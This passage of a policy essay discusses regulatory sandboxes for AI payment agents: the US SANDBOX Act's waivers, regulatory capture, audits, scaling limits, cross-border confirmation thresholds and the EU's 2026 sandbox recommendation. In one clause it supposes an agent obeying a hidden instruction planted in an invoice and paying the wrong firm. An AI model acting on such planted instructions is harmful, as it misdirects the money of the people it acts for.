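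2. The Director sends the application within 14 days to each agency responsible for those rules.
3. Each agency has 90 days to decide and give its reasons, and may ask for 30 more. If it doesn't answer, the Director presumes that it has no objection and may proceed.
4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the Director, who may approve the waiver on finding that the company has dealt with the agency's concerns.
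5. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. The waiver lasts two years, and the Director can renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

The weakest point is the rule that grants a waiver when an agency does not respond by the deadline. An agency may miss the deadline because it has too few staff, or because an official who wants to help a company deliberately does nothing. Neither case would leave a written reason to examine. The bill lets courts review agencies' recorded decisions, renewals and revocations, but it does not list waivers granted through silence, so a challenger might first have to persuade a court to hear the case.

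The Director would also have conflicting roles. Besides handling companies' applications, the Director could apply for waivers to advance the use of AI. If an agency refused one, the Director would write the reply to the agency's objections and then decide whether that reply was good enough. But any company could apply to use a waiver the Director obtained, which reduces the privilege that Knight and Mitchell fear.

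The bill would require agencies to seek advice from the private sector and technical experts, but not from consumer groups. Agencies would weigh the benefits against risks to health and safety, "economic damage" and unfair or deceptive practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. That definition might exclude money that an agent sent to the wrong supplier, and any loss to the bakery, which is a business.

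Companies would report their results near the beginning, middle and end of the two years, and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. Each year the Director would report the programme's benefits and harms to Congress and list rules that Congress should amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could vote on the list under a fast procedure. This would connect trials to changes in the law more directly than almost any fintech sandbox does. But the bill doesn't require a comparison group, an independent evaluator or a definition of "safely" before the trial, so Congress could quickly make permanent law based on weak evidence.

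According to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*, the bill aims to let developers test and launch AI without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" holding them back, and to use reports on the waivers to inform later policy. The bill does include protections. Customers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages, companies would have to warn them that a product was still being tested, and the Director would have to consult the public on the criteria for judging applications.

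Critics regard the experiment as a pretext for deregulation. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, the Center for American Progress calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The National Consumer Law Center, which joined other groups in opposing the bill, objects in its *Letter opposing S. 2750* that waivers could last up to a decade. The bill's text makes this objection reasonable. The Director must renew a waiver unless circumstances have changed or the company has broken its agreement, and a test that lasts ten years on those terms looks more like a lasting exemption.

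The bill had not become law when AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* summarised it from a copy dated February 2026. By June the Senate had taken no action on it since sending it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to Congress Docket's *S. 2750 SANDBOX Act*. In August, civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove separate AI sandbox provisions from the CLARITY Act, a digital assets bill, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

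### Why agent infrastructure is more exposed

A regulator of AI agents may deal with the same few companies at every stage. Google and Anthropic, for example, created agent protocols and also provide technology for official sandboxes. These companies know more about the technology than almost anyone, so a regulator would be unwise to exclude them.

The usual checks on applicants may miss the model suppliers and protocol designers who can also influence a sandbox. Suppose ten banks test a higher limit for payments without confirmation, and all ten use agents built on two companies' models. The regulator chose the banks but may never have assessed the model suppliers. When an agent pays the wrong firm, the supplier's logs may be the only record of whether the model misread an invoice or obeyed a hidden instruction, and the supplier has an interest in blaming the invoice rather than its model.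 If the trial tests only settings that the payment protocol already includes, the protocol's designers have also partly decided what is tested.

A waiver for only one payment network could also help its protocol beat the others, because merchants might build their checkouts around it. Opening the waiver to every network that met the same conditions would avoid this.

### Would safeguards work?

Published entry criteria make crude favouritism easier to spot. But the FCA already publishes its criteria, and a test such as "genuinely innovative" still leaves officials plenty of discretion. The regulator could also publish anonymised reasons for each rejection. If more firms qualified than it could supervise, it could choose among them by lottery, which would make lobbying for the last places pointless. In sandboxes for AI agents, the criteria should cover model suppliers as well as applicants.

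Independent access to data would do more to prevent misleading reports. In the ten-bank trial, an auditor could take a random sample of payments and compare the bank's record, the supplier's log and the merchant's invoice. The regulator should make this access a condition of the waiver, because it will have less bargaining power once the trial starts. The auditor should answer to the regulator rather than to the firms. To protect trade secrets, the auditor could inspect the logs privately and publish only the error rates.

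Seats for affected users would change what the trial measures. Brown and Piroska note that the FCA invited consumer groups to comment on its sandbox only at particular times and after the design work. They recommend giving more parties the power to block decisions. A veto could stop a bad trial, but an established payment company with a "user" seat could also use it to block a competitor's. It would be safer to let representatives of customers and small merchants add a measure to any trial and publish their objections. In the ten-bank trial, the bakery's trade association might add the time it takes to get a refund. Without independent technical advice, its members could succumb to the same cognitive capture as the officials.

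If the regulator fixes the measures in advance, a firm cannot report only what went well. The banks could not switch from reporting mistaken payments to reporting customer satisfaction halfway through. This safeguard depends on the previous one, because a firm that wrote the measures could choose ones that suit it. The regulator also cannot foresee every harm, so it could allow measures to be added during the trial but not dropped, and report the additions separately.

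None of these safeguards deals with officials' later careers. A regulator could bar case officers for, say, a year from joining a firm they had supervised, and have a second officer review any waiver they recommended. A longer ban would make it harder to recruit people who understand agents. That matters because an inexperienced officer may have to rely on a start-up to explain how its agent works, even if the officer has no wish to work there. Firms told Fahy that later groups in the FCA's sandbox had dealt with more junior officers, who knew less law and had less authority to make decisions.

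## Can sandboxes and local rules scale to networks of agents?

A regulator running a ten-bank trial would learn little about the thousands of firms outside it, or about agents that buy from sellers in other countries, even if every participant reported its data honestly.

### Sandbox places and agent numbers

Hong Kong's first group for agents, the current round of the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox and the second group of AI Live Testing have 65 places in total, and not all of them involve agents.

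In August 2025, Spain had the EU's only working AI sandbox, which has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans, according to European Parliament research service figures cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the Act nevertheless requires sandboxes to keep up with demand for places.

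Nobody has a count of the agents in use, and the nearest figures are for web traffic. Hadfield and colleagues note that Cloudflare, which carries much of that traffic, reported in July 2026 that more than half of it was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. The number of agents may have grown much less, because one busy agent can make thousands of requests.

The number of tests a regulator can supervise depends on its staff. Suppose a case officer can handle four tests at a time and each test lasts six months. A regulator with 25 officers could then complete 200 tests a year, and would need 50 years to test agents from 10,000 firms. In the survey by CGAP and the World Bank, regulators put the cost of a sandbox at about $25,000 to more than $1 million. Charging participants would help only a little in the EU, where the Commission's draft rules let authorities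 recover costs from larger companies but generally not from small ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025).

However, sandboxes are unlikely to attract a queue of 10,000 firms. Only 199 applied for the current round of the Supercharged Sandbox, and the ICO expected about 36 organisations to use its proposed scheme through 2040. Most firms that can launch an agent without a regulator's help will do so, and the regulator will learn nothing from them, even if it offers more places.

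Sandboxes are also slow compared with how often new models are released for agents to run on. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, so a six-month test that began with GPT-5 would have spanned two upgrades. The FCA's whole procedure takes 40 to 45 weeks. If a new model comes out during a test, a firm can keep testing the old one and produce results about something it no longer sells, or upgrade and mix results from several models. It could also leave a tenth of its customers on the old model for a few weeks after each upgrade, unless the old model has a known security flaw.

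Some sandbox results still hold after an agent's model is replaced. How quickly sellers notice a cancelled credential, for example, depends on how often their computers check, not on the model. But how often an agent pays the wrong supplier depends heavily on the model, so a slow sandbox is better suited to studying cancelled credentials than payment errors.

### Covering more firms without more case officers

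A regulator can get more out of each place by putting the same question to a group of firms. The European Commission's European Blockchain Sandbox did this across borders, bringing about 20 projects a year together with the regulators whose rules affected them. It presented its third and last report on best practice in February 2026. Germany's data protection authority and two Spanish financial authorities were among the regulators that won an award for their part in that round, according to Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice*. Because the participants discussed legal questions and did not try products on customers, a group like this could agree on who counts as an agent's principal but could not find out how often bakers approve payments they haven't read.

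A shared test environment can take far more firms than a sandbox that tests one product at a time, because each extra firm needs computing time but very little supervision. The regulator could keep simulated sellers, banks and thieves running permanently and let any firm connect its agent. When a supplier released a new model, firms could repeat the tests overnight. Agents from different firms would also interact with each other, which they don't when products are tested separately. But firms would learn to pass the tests they knew about, so the regulator would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

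A class-wide waiver relaxes a rule for every firm that meets published conditions, as Australia's first sandbox did. One decision can therefore cover a thousand firms, but the possible losses grow with the number of firms. The start-up in the earlier example planned to let 200 customers spend up to £500 each a week, or £100,000 a week in total. If a thousand firms tested agents on those terms, the agents could spend up to £100 million a week, and a flaw in a model that many of them shared could put much of that money at risk at once. The waiver would need a spending limit for the whole class as well as for each firm. As spending approached the class limit, the regulator could stop admitting firms or reduce what each customer could spend.

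Automated reporting would cover firms that never enter a sandbox. Payment networks could send the regulator nightly counts of payments, confirmations and frauds. Hadfield and colleagues suggest something similar for AI developers, a "model deployment card" that each company might publish every quarter, with figures such as how often users misuse its models and how reliably the models perform. They argue that developers already have most of this data and could show the more sensitive parts only to auditors or regulators.

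Auditors would not need to check more payments as the number of agents grew. Suppose about 1% of agent payments are mistaken. To estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, auditors need a random sample of about 9,500 payments, whether agents make ten million payments in total or ten billion. Because the auditors would draw from every firm, the similarity of payments within a firm would not widen the margin of error as it did in the trial with 20 firms. At ten minutes a payment, the checks would still take one person about 40 weeks. The sample would also miss agents that pay outside the reporting networks, and a careful thief would probably use such an agent.

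### What has to match?

Automated reports from several places are comparable only if everyone fills them in the same way, and agents that trade with each other also need a shared format. If one place states its confirmation threshold in pounds and another in pence, an agent may read a £200 threshold as 200 pence and ask the baker to confirm everything over £2. Both sides need to use the same field, unit and method of signing messages. They also need to agree on what the number means, such as whether it applies to each payment or to a day's total. The number itself can differ between places. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise let the contents of an agent's profile vary between industries while keeping some fields standard.

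American sales taxes show that shared formats can coexist with thousands of local tax rates. More than 10,000 states, counties, cities and districts have their own rates. About half of the states have joined the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, under which each state still decides what to tax but has to use common definitions. A member may tax candy or exempt it, but it can't count a sweet that contains flour as candy. Members publish their rates and boundaries as data files, and a seller who relies on a file is not liable for errors in it. Local rates change only at the start of a quarter, so software suppliers know when to look for new ones.

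The agreement is voluntary, and the four most populous states, California, Texas, Florida and New York, have not joined. Sellers who sell nationwide must deal with those states separately.

### A £120 order across a border

Suppose the bakery is in a place where agents must ask before paying more than £200, and its agent orders £120 of flour from a mill in a place where the threshold is £50. The agent can pay at once under the bakery's local rule, but has to ask the baker first under the mill's.

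The two places might agree that the stricter rule governs. The agent would then have to ask, and the £200 threshold would apply to fewer payments than its legislators intended. If half of buyers and half of sellers are in places with a £200 threshold, and they trade without regard to borders, both parties are in such places for only a quarter of payments. If the payment company's location also counted, and half of those companies were in such places, the share would fall to an eighth. The regulator that chose £200 would therefore get much less evidence about its rule.

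Developers might go further and apply £50 everywhere to save trouble. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when companies follow EU rules worldwide for this sort of reason. Bradford says the effect depends partly on whether separate versions would be too difficult or expensive. An agent can easily look up a threshold, so the pressure to use one number should be weaker than the pressure to use one protocol.

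If the home rule governs, the agent pays without asking, so it matters a lot whose home counts. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota soon abolished its ceiling on rates, and Citibank moved its credit card business there. Companies that provide agents could similarly move to places with looser rules if "home" meant where they were registered. They would have much less room to do this if it meant where the principal lives or trades, because few bakers would relocate just to avoid approving payments on their phones.

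If the seller's rule governs, the agent must find out that the rule exists and then ask the baker. Each regulator would have to publish its values in a signed, machine-readable list with the dates on which they apply. The agent would find the mill's location, fetch the current value, check the signature and compare £120 with £50. An agent with an out-of-date list could break the law by accident. A mill might also give a false location to avoid losing sales when bakers ignore their prompts, so the agent would need an independent record of where the mill is registered.

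For this setting, the rule of the place where the payer lives or trades seems the best of the three. The threshold mainly protects the baker, who can vote for the legislators responsible for it, and fraud reports from that place would cover the same people as the rule. The mill could still ask for confirmation of any order it found suspicious, as AP2 already allows. Request limits, however, protect the seller's computers from overload, so the seller's local rule would suit them better. A regulator who wants local variation would have to decide separately for each setting which place's rule applies.

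### Why places copy too much or differ too much

Clear rules about whose threshold applies would make local experiments possible, but each place also needs a reason to run one, because it can wait and copy its neighbour's results without running its own experiment. Steven Callander and Bård Harstad model this problem mathematically in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), where districts with different preferences decide whether to experiment and which policy to try.

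A simplified example with invented numbers shows the incentives. Two places are each looking for a better payment rule, which would be worth £10 million to each of them. A trial costs £3 million and has a 50% chance of finding one. If both run trials, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds.

| What the places do | Place A's average gain | Place B's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
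| A runs a trial and B waits to copy the result | £2m | £5m | £7m |
| Both run trials of rules that are easy to copy | £4.5m | £4.5m | £9m |
| Both run trials of rules that cost £2.4m to adapt | £3.9m | £3.9m | £7.8m |

A and B gain the most in total when both run trials of rules that are easy to copy, but this arrangement is unstable. Once A commits to a trial, B gains £5 million by waiting and only £4.5 million by running its own. A can prevent this by testing a rule that B would find expensive to adapt. If adapting it would cost B £2.4 million, B gains £3.8 million by waiting and £3.9 million by running a trial, so it runs the trial. B has the same reason to make its own rule expensive for A to adapt, so both places run trials, but of rules that are less useful to each other.

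Callander and Harstad's main result is that districts deciding separately choose policies that are too different, in order to discourage others from free-riding. The districts would do best together if they tried similar policies, because each could then use the other's discoveries. A jurisdiction probably wouldn't deliberately set an unusual confirmation threshold to discourage copying, but its payments industry could produce a similar effect less visibly by asking for rules tied to local bank cards or the national identity system, which foreign regulators couldn't easily copy.

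Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let districts experiment first and then impose one of the successful policies on all of them. Each district wants its own policy to be chosen, so it has reason to try one that the others could accept. A district that doesn't experiment may have a neighbour's policy forced on it. The prospect of selection can therefore lead districts to run more trials and to try more similar policies. But a district may have to give up a policy that works well there because another district's policy was chosen.

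A contest also gives places a reason to make their trials look successful. The model largely rules this out by assuming that everyone can see whether an experiment worked. In China, where the central government chooses among local trials, local governments spent more than usual while their trials were under way. A place competing to have its £200 threshold adopted everywhere might similarly hire extra fraud investigators just until the decision is made.

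A central body could instead pay part of the cost of each trial. In the invented example, a £600,000 grant per trial would make running one more attractive than waiting, even if the rules were easy to copy. The two grants would cost £1.2 million and raise the total gain from £7 million to £9 million. The central body would need to make the grants conditional on publishing full results, including failures.

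### Forty-four applications and no live test

Regulators have tried joint trials, with poor results so far. In January 2019 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators that the FCA helped to found, invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Seventeen regulators took part and 44 firms applied. The regulators chose eight firms to develop testing plans, but none reached a live test because none could produce a plan that satisfied every regulator involved.

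A firm is unlikely to be admitted by several regulators at once. If each regulator accepts one applicant in five and they judge independently, two regulators will both accept one in 25, and three will all accept one in 125. In practice, regulators tend to favor the same firms, which improves the odds, but each extra country adds more conditions and another chance of refusal. A shared application form reduces paperwork, but each regulator can still refuse.

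Other efforts focus on exchanging experience. The European Forum for Innovation Facilitators brings together the staff of national fintech sandboxes and advice desks. PwC Legal describes it as an informal forum where national authorities share what they have learned and try to agree on new products. In Asia, an industry association has begun a 12-month programme on payments by agents in Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* that it seeks regional alignment without identical rules and plans to send recommendations to the intergovernmental group APEC in 2027. All seven members of its advisory committee are companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and Amazon, so consumers will depend on regulators to raise their concerns.

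### The EU's recommendation of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in a Council Recommendation. It sets out the minimum elements of a shared framework, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). National rules should specify who can take part, who is liable for harm, how authorities protect confidential information and how a firm can bring its product to market after a test. Authorities should be able to stop a test that fails or could do harm.

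The recommendation also encourages sandboxes that span several countries. The countries would agree on how to allow the experiment, which authority does what and which legal arrangements apply. That could help with the problem that made the global network's pilot fail, since regulators would settle their conditions before firms applied. For a trial of confirmation thresholds, the countries could also agree on whose threshold applies to an order like the bakery's.

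Guidance exists on collecting and analysing results, and member states and the Commission are encouraged to write joint guidance on evaluation. This guidance may be the most useful part for technical parameters. If ten countries count mistaken payments in the same way, they can compare their results even when their sandboxes admit different products.

The European Commission's recommendation on sandboxes is not binding. The Commission had earlier said that a European Innovation Act would contain a standard legal definition of sandboxes and basic principles for them. Denmark's government asked for general principles that countries could adapt, according to Science|Business. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the Act without the sandbox provisions and put those in the separate recommendation. *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* explains that this leaves room for countries'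 different legal systems, resources and experience.

Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, thinks the proposal is more ambitious than it looks and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Such simplification is possible if national authorities publish comparable results and legislators act on them. But the record of fintech sandboxes suggests that authorities seldom publish such results unless they have a duty to, and a recommendation can't create that duty.

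The framework is also meant for areas where EU legislation doesn't already provide for sandboxes, according to the Commission press release in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). The AI Act has its own provisions for AI sandboxes, but the recommendation could still matter for agents if a country set up a sandbox for payment credentials under its financial rules.

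### Does a result count in another country?

The AI Act goes further than the recommendation. Article 58 requires common rules ensuring that every member state recognises participation in another's sandbox, with the same legal effects across the EU.

If the start-up tests its agent in Spain, German authorities should recognise that it took part in a sandbox and take the Spanish exit report into account, but this does not oblige them to accept the agent. The report does not prove that the agent complies with the Act. Ahern contrasts it with official technical standards, which give firms that follow them a presumption of compliance, and suspects that firms may prefer to use the standards. A Spanish sandbox also does not settle how Germany applies its payment or consumer law.

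Ahern also fears "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms look for the country that reads the Act most leniently. Stronger recognition would make this worse unless the sandboxes applied similar tests, because a report from a lenient country would count as much as one from a strict country. CIPL (2025) therefore asks regulators to promote mutual recognition by aligning their evaluation criteria and procedures.

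A single EU-wide sandbox would avoid some of these difficulties. The Commission proposed that its AI Office run one from 2028 alongside the national ones, according to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Firms would then deal with one authority on the AI Act. But the AI Office would face the same shortage of case officers, and payments supervisors would still have to take part.

Authorities could start by accepting each other's measurements without accepting each other's decisions. If a Spanish test shows that an issuer's software cancels a stolen credential within four minutes, and the same software is used in Germany, German officials have little reason to repeat the test. A finding that Spanish bakers read their approval requests carefully is less likely to apply in Germany. The same is true of a finding of low fraud, because thieves may have been active elsewhere during the test. An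 exit report would be more useful abroad if it listed these kinds of results separately and included the software version, the number of payments and the definition of each measure.

### One protocol with local values, or one rule?

Full harmonisation would give every place the same protocol and threshold, say £100. Sellers would need only one checkout, firms could not choose a place with laxer rules, and nobody would have to decide whose law governs the bakery's flour. But regulators could no longer compare how different rules work in different places. If £100 were the wrong threshold, every place would have the same problem, and all the governments involved would have to agree to change it. That process has taken the EU more than 17 months for its ledger cap.

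A common protocol with local values still allows places to be compared and lets each one correct its own mistakes quickly. It costs more to run, because agents need up-to-date lists of rules, small sellers need software that reads them, and courts will have to handle cases where the lists are wrong. Thieves can also read the lists and target the places with the highest thresholds. The protocol's maintainers gain influence too, because the fields they choose limit which rules a place can try. If they include a field for the amount but none for whether the agent has paid the seller before, no place can try a rule that applies only to new sellers.

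Limiting places to a few values would reduce the testing developers have to do. If 30 places each chose their own threshold, developers would have 900 combinations of buyer's and seller's rules to test. If the places had to choose between £50, £100 and £200, there would be nine. Regulators would also learn more, because about ten places would share each value and one unusual place would affect the results less. A place that found two of the values equally acceptable could choose between them by lottery, which would give some of the benefits of random assignment.

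After a year or two, the participants could drop a threshold that had clearly done worse, much as Callander and Harstad suggest. They should be slower to drop one when only two remain. Fraud will change after the trial ends, and if every place uses the same threshold by then, nobody will be able to tell whether a different one would work better. Two or three places could agree to keep a different threshold so that the comparison can continue, and the others could compensate them for any extra losses.

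Some settings, such as the limit on open mandates and the trigger for an emergency stop, leave little room for local variation. Regulators would have to agree on one value at a time for these settings and compare it with what came before.
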